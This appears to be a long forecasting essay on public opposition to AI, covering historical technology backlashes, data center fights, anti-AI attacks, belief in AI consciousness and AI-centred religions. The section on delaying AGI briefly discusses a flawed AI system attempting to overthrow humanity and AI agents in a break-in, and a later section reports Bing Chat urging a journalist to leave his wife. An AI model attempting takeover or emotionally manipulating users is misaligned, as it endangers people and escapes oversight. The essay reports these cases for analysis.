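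The government hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet in *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that threshing machines did not return on their old scale. Farmers apparently decided that the savings were not worth the risk of arson.

### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In CBS News and *New York Times* polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% soon after the accident.

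Opponents of nuclear power had organised before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1976, they put a measure to restrict nuclear power on the California ballot, which voters rejected by about two to one. The following year, police arrested around 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook construction site in New Hampshire. After the accident, the movement drew far larger crowds, including about 200,000 people in New York that September.

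Orders for nuclear plants in the United States had fallen sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction had become expensive. They eventually cancelled some of the reactors ordered in 1973 and all of those ordered from 1974 until the accident. About 50 reactors that were under construction or awaiting a licence in 1979 still opened. Opposition and stricter rules added to delays and costs in an industry that was already in trouble.

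France built most of its reactors in the same period despite large protests. In a 1986 comparison of four countries, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt attributed much of the difference to how open each government was to opponents. French campaigners faced a centralised state and a national electricity company, while Americans could use licensing hearings, courts, state governments and referendums.

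### Genetically modified crops

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops succeeded even though the crops had caused no disaster. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. That scare, though unrelated to genetic modification, gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who told them food was safe.

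Campaigners pressured supermarkets, which could replace GM ingredients cheaply. Several large British chains had removed them from their own products by 1999. That year, a group of European governments began a block on new approvals that lasted until 2004. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation of a GM crop even after the European Union approves it, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

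But Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed. Farmers could not easily replace it, and shoppers do not see it on a label. In the United States, more than 90% of soya and maize is now genetically modified.

### Why some movements stop a technology

| Movement | Who could refuse? | What would refusal cost them? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines, England | Farmers | More expensive threshing | The state crushed the riots, but many farmers gave up the machines |
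| Nuclear power, United States | Utilities, regulators, courts and states | Little once demand slowed | No new orders for about three decades |
| Nuclear power, France | Mainly the national government | More dependence on imported oil | Rapid construction |
| GM food, Europe | Supermarkets and governments | Little | Almost no cultivation |
| GM animal feed, Europe | Importers and farmers | Expensive substitutes | Large imports continued |

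Movements were most successful when several bodies each had the power to refuse and little to lose by refusing. Public anger alone does not explain the results, since France and the United States both had large anti-nuclear protests but different outcomes. Like the panics Orben describes, these cases cannot show how often new technologies provoke resistance.

A county board often loses little by rejecting a data center, especially if it expects few permanent jobs from it. The AI company can then build somewhere else. A hospital or government that has come to depend on AI would lose much more by giving it up. This suggests that opponents will continue to win many local fights without stopping the wider use of AI.

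### Would a backlash delay AGI?

Miller thinks moral stigma would slow AI research. He argues that once people see the research as immoral, talented graduates avoid it, investors and suppliers withdraw, and politicians gain by attacking it. Stigma needs no treaty or new agency, so it could take effect faster than regulation and spread across borders. titotal's argument relies instead on a flawed AI system trying to overthrow humanity too early, which becomes more likely as the number of such systems grows.

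Suppose, for illustration, that 20 flawed systems each have an independent 5% chance of making such an attempt. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The attempt must still fail visibly and frighten governments enough to act. The break-in at Hugging Face was a partial test, and the polls hardly changed afterwards. But the AI agents involved were not trying to overthrow anyone, so a more frightening attack might still provoke a strong response.

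Blocking data centers could also delay AGI by limiting computing power. If AGI required 100 times today's computing power, tripling it every year would take 4.2 years. Increasing it 2.5-fold every year would take 5.0 years, a delay of about ten months. Actual opposition may have a smaller effect. The Week reports 3,000 planned facilities. The 75 projects delayed or cancelled in early 2026 equal about 2.5% of that total, and developers may move some of the 75 elsewhere. Companies short of computing power could also prioritize training their best models and limit what customers can use.

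One reason to doubt that a backlash would go further is that the public does not rank AI highly as an issue. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on such issues. This is a stronger reason to doubt a national moratorium than to doubt local bans. Eight thousand people in one Georgia county can worry a five-member board even if few voters elsewhere have heard of the project.

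International competition also limits what a national movement can achieve. In the September CBS poll, most Americans thought their country needed AI to compete, and many people in China and India view AI more favourably than Americans do. GM crops are a discouraging precedent for Miller's hope that stigma will spread, since European disgust did not stop American farmers from growing them. This objection applies less to titotal's argument, because an AI attack could threaten rival governments at the same time.

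Heavy daily use of AI makes a boycott less likely, but it is weak evidence that people will accept data centers nearby. Someone who relies on a chatbot can oppose a local data center and lose nothing if the company builds it in the next state. If enough local bans made AI scarce or expensive, users would have to choose between easy access to AI and keeping data centers away, and some of the present opposition might disappear.

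A partisan split could also weaken the movement. Opposition to local data centers is unusually bipartisan, with 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed in Gallup's survey. But Democrats have now won elections by campaigning on the issue, and FOX 2 Detroit reports that President Trump said communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor". If Republican opposition falls well below 63% in the next comparable poll while Democratic opposition holds, the split that Herd feared will have begun.

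Even a united movement would need 60 votes in the Senate for most federal laws, and the president could veto them. Over the next two years, the movement is therefore much more likely to raise costs and cause projects to relocate than to delay AGI by several years. A longer delay would probably require a disaster that people clearly blamed on AI, followed by cooperation between the United States and China.

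### Attacks on people and property

In October 2026, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) assessed anti-AI violence for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Two attacks met the study's definition of terrorism, according to a Brazilian account of it, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Neither killed anyone, and the study found no link between them.

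On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had publicly supported a data center in his district, and a city commission had approved a zoning change for it five days earlier. It is unclear from the note whether the attacker was angry about AI, water or something else. Exame reported no arrest.

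Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and, according to Nolan, warned that AI would cause human extinction. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including attempted murder.

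The motives in other cases are less clear. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, someone fired a gun nearby, but Nolan reports that it was uncertain whether Altman was the target. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) covers a 23-year-old accused of placing an explosive device in June at an Arizona substation that serves data centers, but gives no motive. Vandals had also destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped licence-plate cameras by early September, though many may have objected to surveillance rather than AI.

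Violence should be forecast separately from protest because one person can carry out an attack, whereas a national protest requires thousands of fairly ordinary opponents. If the number of opponents doubled, attendance at protests might double without any change in the small number of people who would use a weapon. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from an attack and from violence in general.

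Campaigning and violence can even move in opposite directions. McCabe identifies the belief that peaceful methods have failed as a possible cause of radicalisation. If so, winning 40 local votes could encourage campaigning and make violence less attractive, while having a series of votes ignored could do the reverse. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that AI may also create social conditions that have historically led to political violence. These conditions would raise the risk over years without making an attack likely after any particular milestone.

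With only two attacks, a forecaster cannot estimate the rate precisely. Two between 1 January and 22 October correspond to about 2.5 a year. If attacks happened independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be

1 − e^(−2.5) = 92%.

But two attacks are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 9 a year, which puts the chance of at least one attack in a year between 26% and nearly 100%. The attacks also came four days apart, so the second attacker may have copied the first, although the study found no evidence of this. Imitation would produce clusters of attacks separated by long quiet periods, making an attack-free year more likely than the formula gives.

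A forecast of a fatal attack also requires an estimate of how often such attacks kill someone. At a rate of 2.5 attacks a year, the chance of at least one fatal attack that year would be 22% if one in ten attacks killed someone, and 39% if one in five did.

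## Forecasting belief that AI systems are conscious

Some people may turn against AI companies because they think the companies mistreat their AI systems. Polls about jobs, data centers or human survival would miss this motive, which depends on believing that an AI system is conscious (it has subjective experience) or sentient (some of its experiences feel good or bad).

The belief that AI systems are conscious needs a separate forecast because it can spread while the facts about AI consciousness stay the same. Suppose a company rewrites its chatbot's instructions so that the chatbot mentions its moods and a fear of deletion. More users may then think it has feelings, even though the underlying model has not changed and scientists have learned nothing new. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that changes to the generated text alone can alter the features that influence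 people's judgments. A company could also train a chatbot to deny having feelings, which might lower belief whether or not the denial was true.

People who believe AI is conscious can also respond in very different ways. Some may want to protect AI systems or stop anyone from building them, and many want both. A few may start to worship them.

### Causes of belief

In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) considers what people will believe about AI sentience and leaves open whether AI will ever be sentient. He expects people's beliefs to depend on features of the AI systems, social influences and their own interests.

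People instinctively look for minds behind faces, voices and purposeful behaviour, so an AI system should seem more sentient if it looks human, remembers past conversations, acts without being asked and expresses emotion. Experts are more likely to look at how the system works inside, because a system trained to imitate people can show signs of feeling without having whatever produces those signs in people. A lifelike companion might convince many users but few experts, while a system whose design matches a leading theory of consciousness might convince many experts but few users.

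Social influences include the views of experts, friends, religious leaders and the media, but Caviola focuses mostly on emotional bonds. Millions of people already use AI companions such as Replika. When Replika removed its erotic features, many users were distressed and compared the relationship to one with a human partner. People this attached may come to believe their companion has feelings too.

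People may resist believing that AI systems are conscious because the belief conflicts with their interests. If AI systems could suffer, companies might have to limit how they use them, and customers would pay more. People often deny that animals have minds when admitting it would make them uncomfortable about eating meat, and Caviola expects similar reasoning about AI. But some companies could gain from the belief. A company selling AI companions may earn more if its customers feel that their companions are conscious, while a company renting out AI accountants would prefer that its customers not think about the question.

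### Belief and behaviour

Someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" may not believe it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that recent studies treat such statements as beliefs, although the same words can express many different attitudes. A user might mean it the way a reader calls a character in a novel lonely. Other users may sincerely believe it but mention it only in a diary or to the chatbot. A forecaster who counts Reddit posts to measure this belief would therefore include some people who don't hold it and miss some who do.

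People may also treat AI kindly without believing that it can feel. In an experiment that Caviola ran with Carter Allen, people could earn more money in a game by "harming" GPT-4, which then produced a long description of its pain and pleas to stop. Participants rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, on a scale where 100 is a human's. On average they harmed it in 1.8 of three rounds, and many explained their restraint by saying that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. Caviola sees this as reluctance, though participants still took the money in more than half of the rounds.

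Many people believe animals can suffer but eat them anyway. Belief in AI sentience could likewise become widespread without changing many votes or purchases. Caviola suggests testing how real the belief is by seeing what people will give up for an AI system, such as money they would otherwise spend on themselves. Forecasts about petitions or boycotts therefore need separate resolution criteria from forecasts about belief.

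### A period of disagreement

Caviola describes three possible futures: lasting skepticism, gradual acceptance, and a period of confusion and disagreement. He considers the third plausible but gives no probability.

His main reason is that there is no agreed test for consciousness. Theories of it are multiplying, so each side of a public argument will probably be able to find experts who support it. Attachment to AI companions would push some people towards belief, while the cost of protecting AI would push others away from it. People already disagree about whether AI could ever have feelings. In a study by Ali Ladak and Caviola, 44% thought it never could, 25% thought it might, and 31% were unsure.

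Caviola worries that the issue could become as politically divisive as abortion, though he thinks widespread violence is unlikely. As of June 2026, there was no sign of a party split over AI rights. In a poll of registered voters reported by Rowland, 11% of both Democrats and Republicans thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Among voters under 30, 21% thought so, so people may divide by age on this before they divide by party.

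### Respect and a ban

The main repeated survey on these questions is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021. It is the source of the earlier figure that 17% of Americans in late 2024 believed sentient AI already existed.

The AIMS surveys show little change in the share of people who think sentient AI is possible. It was 35% in 2021, 38% in 2023 and 35% in 2024, and differences this small could be due to chance. During that time, a Google engineer publicly claimed that one of the company's language models had subjective experience, and ChatGPT reached a mass audience. But *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that both the tendency to see minds in AI and moral concern for it rose significantly from 2021 to 2023. The Institute ran the survey again in 2025, but the summary doesn't include the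 results, so a forecaster's baseline is nearly two years old.

People who expect sentient AI tend to expect it soon. In 2023, the median forecast was five years, but that median may not cover all respondents. In 2021, the survey counted people who thought sentient AI already existed as answering zero years and left out those who thought it would never exist. If the 2023 survey did the same and left out the 24% who thought sentient AI impossible, then half of the remaining 76%, or 38% of all respondents, expected it within five years.

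People are less likely to support moral consideration for sentient AI when it requires a greater commitment. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that in 2021, 75% of Americans thought sentient AI deserved respect, but only 48% would include it in the "moral circle" and 37% supported legal rights for it. The survey also found that 58% wanted a global ban on developing sentient AI. According to the Sentience Institute, support for both legal rights and a ban was well above what Metaculus forecasters had predicted. In 2023, 71% thought sentient AI deserved respect and 38% supported legal rights. Published summaries put support for a ban that year at either 62% or 69%, probably because the Institute ran two surveys.

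Most people want both respect for sentient AI and a ban on it. These views are compatible because someone can oppose creating sentient AI and still think it should be treated with respect if it exists. Similarly, most Americans think human cloning is wrong, but many of them would presumably want a cloned child to have a good life.

Many individuals must hold both views. In 2021, 75% and 58% added up to 133%, so at least 33% agreed with both statements, ignoring people with no opinion. If the answers were unrelated, the share agreeing with both would be

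0.749 × 0.577 = 0.43, or 43%.

This is probably more accurate, because Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution about developing sentient AI and moral consideration for it. Some of the overlap may also come from people who agree with any statement a pollster reads to them.

People could support a ban because they fear sentient AI or because they want to prevent its suffering, and the 2021 results fit fear better. People who were more cautious about developing sentient AI tended to see AI as more threatening and to expect its welfare to be a less important issue in the future. A milestone that makes AI seem conscious could therefore increase support for a ban even if it creates little sympathy.

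Support for rights depends on how the question is worded. When AIMS respondents were asked about AI that is already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for it. In the 2026 poll that Rowland reports, respondents were asked about "advanced AI systems" and could choose either eventual rights or the view that AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% of all voters chose eventual rights, and 77% chose the tool option. A forecaster who compared these polls could mistake the difference in wording for a drop in support.

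### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers and the public make similar forecasts about AI consciousness but want different policies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
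| Median probability that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median probability that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Developers should never build such AI | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
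| Developers should begin safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |

When the survey instead asked for the year the probability would reach 50%, AI researchers and the public both gave a median of 2050. That median may be too early, because respondents could not answer "never". AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, so the similar forecasts do not show that the public agrees with people who study it.

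Public support for a ban was much lower in this survey than in AIMS, where 66% supported one in 2024. Part of the reason is that AIMS leaves out "no opinion" answers and has no neutral option, while this survey had both a midpoint and "I don't know". Counting only people who took a side, support for a government ban was 31 / (31 + 41), or 43%. That is still far below 66%, so the wording or the samples must also matter. For example, "subjective experience" may sound less alarming than "sentience".

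In one survey, the median member of the public would give an AI system some moral consideration if they were 67% confident that it was conscious. The median estimate of the chance that AI was already conscious was 5%, so belief would have to rise a long way to reach that threshold.

Most of the public also thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Most AI researchers did not think so for any task in the survey. If AI becomes a successful therapist, people may decide that it is conscious or that therapy never required consciousness. Caviola thinks society may keep raising its standard of evidence in this way, so success at such a job may not increase belief that AI is conscious.

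### Which milestones would change belief

Researchers have done little work on what makes people see AI as conscious, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), and the available experiments mostly find small effects.

The most ambitious study, by Ladak and Caviola, asked people to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague called Emma. She seemed entirely human, but participants then learned that she was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant than to her. Other versions asked participants to imagine they had known Emma for a year, or described her as a digital copy of a human brain or as having a lifelike robotic body. These changes raised her rating slightly at most, and never clearly above the ant's. Giving her a biological body with a chip in place of the brain also made little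 difference.

The experts' opinion also had little effect. Caviola concludes that it slightly increased belief, but reports an average rating of 8.6 out of 100 with it and 13.8 without it, so he seems to have swapped the two numbers.

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang et al., 2025) found that people in a small Korean sample saw more consciousness in passages in which the AI reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less in passages that displayed knowledge. If this result holds up, a chatbot that talks about being lonely could convince more people that it is conscious than one that proves a theorem.

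| Milestone | Why it might raise belief | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The system seems to have a continuous life | None found for memory by itself |
| A stable personality | Users feel they know an individual | Weak: a year of consistent behaviour barely changed Emma's rating |
| A human-like body | It sets off instincts about faces and movement | Mixed: some studies find an effect of appearance, but Emma's body added little |
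| Refusing to deny its own experience | It may look like someone resisting a gag | None found; in the GPT-4 game, pleas and thanks came with a rise of 5.6 points out of 100 |
| Unprompted talk about its own feelings | It resembles how people reveal their minds | Some for emotional text, none found for whether the user prompted it |

Participants gave Emma low ratings, but people might respond differently to a real system. Participants had to imagine Emma, and they may have pictured something more robotic than the description. The game with GPT-4 used a real system, but only briefly.

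Evidence is inconsistent on whether people who use AI more are more likely to believe it is conscious. A 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it, but people who already saw a mind in it may have chosen to use it more. The median rating was only 16 out of 100. In the earlier comparison of survey samples by Pauketat and colleagues, the sample with more experience talking to AI was less likely to think sentient AI existed.

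A popular AI companion that combines memory, a stable personality and emotional conversation is probably the milestone most likely to change belief, because it would influence many people every day for months. A single dramatic refusal by an AI to deny having feelings would attract more news coverage, but many people would probably take it for a malfunction or an act. Participants in the GPT-4 game saw its pleas in roughly this way.

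Companies could test whether long-term memory makes people more likely to believe an AI is conscious by randomly giving consenting users of a companion app versions with and without it for six months. Researchers could then ask questions like those in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), which cover how much mind people see in an AI, how they think others should treat it, how threatened they feel and whether they support a ban. They should also offer users a small payment to keep or spend on the companion's supposed welfare, to see whether any new belief affects what users do.

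## Forecasting religious movements and religious responses

A prediction that "AI will start a religion" could come true if twelve people met to pray to a chatbot, or if millions privately felt that a chatbot was holy. People also use the phrase loosely to mean fear of an AI apocalypse, a pope's statement about AI, or churchgoers losing their faith. These outcomes need separate forecasts because evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the others.

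| Outcome | What would count | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that revere AI | A named group with shared practices and members whom outsiders can count | Financial filings, attendance, dated records of meetings |
| Apocalyptic beliefs about AI | People who expect AI to end or transform the world and arrange their lives around it | Surveys that ask about choices as well as beliefs |
| Responses by established religions | An official statement or rule, or the use of AI in worship | The religious body's own publications |
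| Changes in ordinary belief | A change in attendance, prayer or belief in God | Long-running surveys |

### Groups that revere AI

A new religious movement is a recently formed group with shared beliefs and practices about sacred or ultimate matters. The best-known one centred on AI is Way of the Future, which the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski set out to establish in September 2015. According to Barbour's *Technology will never be a god*, the group's stated aim in its California filings was to "develop and promote the realisation of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Journalists around the world wrote about it in 2017, but no public record shows a regular congregation. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he said he was reviving it with a couple of thousand people, though this was his own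 figure and some of them may only have expressed interest.

Theta Noir, an artists' collective that appeared in the early 2020s, awaits a benevolent superintelligence it calls MENA. It has produced music, texts and rituals, so its practices are more visible than those of Way of the Future. But people can enjoy the music without revering a machine, and following the group online doesn't make someone a member.

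In 2025, journalists began writing about "spiralism", a name for loosely connected people who post mystical texts, produced with chatbots, about spirals and awakening. The similar themes may come from the chatbots rather than a shared creed, and nobody knows how many of the accounts belong to sincere believers. In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, posted scriptures for a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Its "members" were AI agents, whose users could tell them what to post.

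No outsider seems to have verified the membership of any of these groups, and Way of the Future lasted only about five years in its original form. A forecaster who measured AI religion by the number of news articles about it would have greatly overestimated it.

Surveys can also exaggerate membership. On the 2001 census, about 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi, after the knights in *Star Wars*, and about 177,000 did so in 2011. Many were presumably joking or protesting against the question. A forecast about AI religion should therefore require evidence of practice, such as a finding by an independent researcher that 10,000 people have attended a group's meetings at least monthly for two years.

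### Revelations from a chatbot

People can form spiritual beliefs about AI without joining a group. In May 2025, *Rolling Stone* published accounts from people whose partners or relatives had come to believe that ChatGPT had revealed cosmic secrets to them or given them a divine mission. These anecdotes come mostly from distressed relatives and cannot show how common such beliefs are or whether some of the users were already becoming ill.

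Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a better-documented case later that year. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could read the chat logs, in which the chatbot assured her she was not crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking stimulant medication, so the chatbot may have been only one of several causes.

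In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them had religious delusions or how many would have had symptoms anyway.

Spiritual language is even weaker evidence of belief. The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026) looks back at fieldwork in Silicon Valley about 25 years earlier and describes talk of software that feels "alive" or has "a spirit of its own". Such talk may express only frustration with a program that nobody fully understands. The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?* quotes Avi Schiffmann comparing the relationship offered by a wearable chatbot called Friend to "talking to a God", but he created the product he was describing.

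Private revelations from chatbots may not combine into a movement. A chatbot can tell every user that they are the chosen one, and someone who believes this has little reason to follow another user's prophet. A movement is more likely to form if users meet online, compare their conversations and agree on which ones are authoritative.

### McArthur's case for AI religions

In *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, the philosopher Neil McArthur (2023) called it inevitable that people would come to revere chatbots as deities, and expected this to happen "very soon". He argued that people who already believe a chatbot is sentient could easily come to see it as a higher being if they also think it is more intelligent than almost any human.

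McArthur lists features that chatbots share with many gods and prophets. Chatbots seem to know almost everything, create poems and pictures almost instantly, feel no hunger or pain, offer guidance to anyone who asks, and do not die. Together, these features can produce awe, which he considers a foundation of religious experience. A chatbot can also write doctrine on request, and users who share its answers could assemble them into a holy text.

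McArthur adds that a chatbot might ask people to worship it. In February 2023, Bing Chat told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted him to leave his wife. McArthur attributes this to the romantic stories in its training data, which also included stories of prophets seeking followers. Later evidence gives this argument some support. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talked to each other at length, they often drifted into spiritual language without being told to.

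Companies could train their chatbots to avoid religious claims, but McArthur doubts this would work for long. ChatGPT told him it had no personal belief system, then readily wrote a play about a prophet with a new theology. He also expects that if enough people want a chatbot that claims to be divine, some company in a permissive country will sell one.

McArthur thinks the eventual size of AI religions is very hard to estimate, but he offers two comparisons. He puts Scientology at roughly half a million followers. If a billion people used chatbots and 0.05% of them worshipped AI, the number of AI worshippers would also be half a million. He also points to a poll that classified 14% of Americans as believers in QAnon, a conspiracy theory that spread online without formal membership.

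The 0.05% rate shows how small a share of users would be enough, but McArthur gives no evidence that it is the right rate. At that rate, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would include 400,000 worshippers. No AI-centred group has shown that it has even 4,000. Many people could be worshipping privately, but the comparison with Scientology would then be misleading, because Scientology has buildings, staff and fees. The QAnon figure counts people who agreed with three statements in a poll, which takes much less commitment than following a religion.

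Chatbots are also less immortal than McArthur suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained. The complaints show how attached people can become to a particular model, but a company can still retire a model that some users revere. McArthur warns that a sudden change to a chatbot's answers could cause its followers anguish or even lead them to attack its designers. The most likely trigger for such a reaction is a product update, which may be unrelated to any capability milestone.

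McArthur expects AI religions to meet mostly online, with no priests, few buildings and endless disputes over doctrine. He mentions Hinduism as a precedent for a religion without a strict hierarchy, but Hinduism also has temples, festivals and families that pass it on to children. A group with none of these has to keep recruiting to replace members who lose interest.

### How fast a group would have to grow

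Most new religious movements stay small, and many soon disappear. The flying-saucer groups of the 1950s are a useful comparison for AI-centred movements because they also expected guidance from a superior intelligence. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, cites the historian Greg Eghigian's finding that local groups came and went quickly, some within a few months, as members quarrelled over personalities, status and what they thought saucers were.

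Suppose an AI-centred group manages to gather 1,000 committed members and then grows by 50% a year. After *t* years it has

N(t) = 1,000 × 1.5^t

members, or about 58,000 after ten years. To reach 2.6 million, roughly 1% of American adults, it would need

t = ln(2,600) / ln(1.5) ≈ 19 years.

If a quarter of the members left each year, the rest would have to recruit three new people for every four members the group had at the start of each year, for 19 years. The group must also survive that long. If, as an illustration, it had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 13.5% chance of lasting 19 years.

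A religious movement can grow by 50% a year for a while. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints reports growing from 280 members in 1830 to about 17,000 in 1840, almost exactly that rate. Over the next decade, growth slowed to about 12% a year. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40% *per decade*. At that rate, a movement with 1,000 members would take about 234 years to reach 2.6 million.

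Chatbots could make recruitment much faster than it was for missionaries on foot. A popular app that declared itself divine might start with 100,000 followers and, growing at 50% a year, reach 2.6 million in about eight years. If such an app gains a large group of practising users, forecasters should substantially raise their estimate of the chance of a mass AI religion within a decade. Until then, one looks very unlikely, while several more small groups look almost certain.

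### Apocalyptic beliefs

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who expect AI to transform the world. She observed a conference in the United Kingdom at which about 60 people, mostly young white men, discussed using technology to end suffering and death. She also followed discussions on LessWrong, including the reaction to a 2010 post in which a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped create it. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk, and said the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage".

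Singler found religious patterns in both places, including promises of new bodies, fear of judgement and calls to act before it was too late. But when she suggested at the conference that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded like talk about a deity, people firmly denied it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 84% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views. Her fieldwork is good evidence that secular people can reuse religious ideas without noticing, but it doesn't establish how common this is, because she studied two small and unusual communities.

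The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls Way of the Future and Roko's thought experiment "literal" examples of religious belief, while anticipating that readers may object. The label fits Way of the Future, which described itself as a religion, much better than it fits Roko's thought experiment, which frightened some atheists.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) argues that warnings about superintelligence follow the plot of older prophecies. In those stories, people in a flawed world hear a prophecy, suffer, face destruction, are rescued by a higher power, and enter paradise. In the AI version, job losses are the suffering, misaligned superintelligence threatens destruction, and the rescuers are researchers who work out how to control it. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

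The comparison may help explain why such warnings appeal to people, but it is a poor reason to dismiss them. Thelot's own example of scientists diverting an asteroid fits the same plot, and an asteroid could still hit the Earth. Contributors to a discussion at The Immanent Frame raise a more practical objection, that talk of a "robot God" distracts from the growing power of AI companies. They could be right even if superintelligence is dangerous.

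Forecasters should not count concern about AI as apocalyptic belief. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but hardly any of them live as though the world is about to end. A better survey would ask whether people have stopped saving for retirement, left a job or decided against having children because of what they expect AI to do. Even these choices may not be religious, since someone could make them after weighing the evidence.

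### When the predicted date passes

Many people would expect believers to become even more committed if superintelligence did not arrive by the date their group had predicted. This expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The psychologists and their paid observers had secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin had predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers.

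No saucers came, and Martin then announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now sought it. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce that discomfort. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to explain away the failure than to admit the prophecy was wrong, and winning converts makes the explanation feel more credible. Dawson (1999) repeats the standard account, in which a faithful core persisted and tried harder to persuade others.

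Kelly argues that this account is false. He used Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. The papers show that the group had tried to win converts well before the flood date. Martin's most important follower, Charles Laughead, had written to editors about the prophecy, and researchers watched him and another member press teenage visitors to accept that they were among the chosen. The group broke up soon after the date passed. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up.

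The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead responded with a passionate speech about faith, which the researchers then used as evidence. Martin produced her message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken came back and declared that his doubts had gone.

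Kelly's evidence about recruitment before the prophesied date and about the researchers' interference is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His evidence that everyone lost their belief is weaker. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and he relies partly on their later silence about the prophecy, which could reflect embarrassment. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments overturn the older research. The theory of cognitive dissonance also does not depend on this case, since psychologists have tested it in many experiments.

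In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) disputes the claim that religious groups generally survive failed prophecies. Researchers find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones, so the known cases make survival look more common than it is. The religion scholar J. Gordon Melton had named five groups as survivors. Kelly reports that two of them disintegrated at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another is impossible to verify.

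Some groups survive failed predictions. Jehovah's Witnesses have outlived several expected dates and now have about nine million active members. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, traces how their governing organisation changed its calculations over four periods, and argues that the organisation never understood prophecy as the kind of prediction Festinger had in mind. Melton had similarly concluded, according to The Journalist's Resource, that believers may not see a failed prediction as a spiritual failure. Yet studies that Kelly cites found that failed dates hurt the Witnesses' recruitment.

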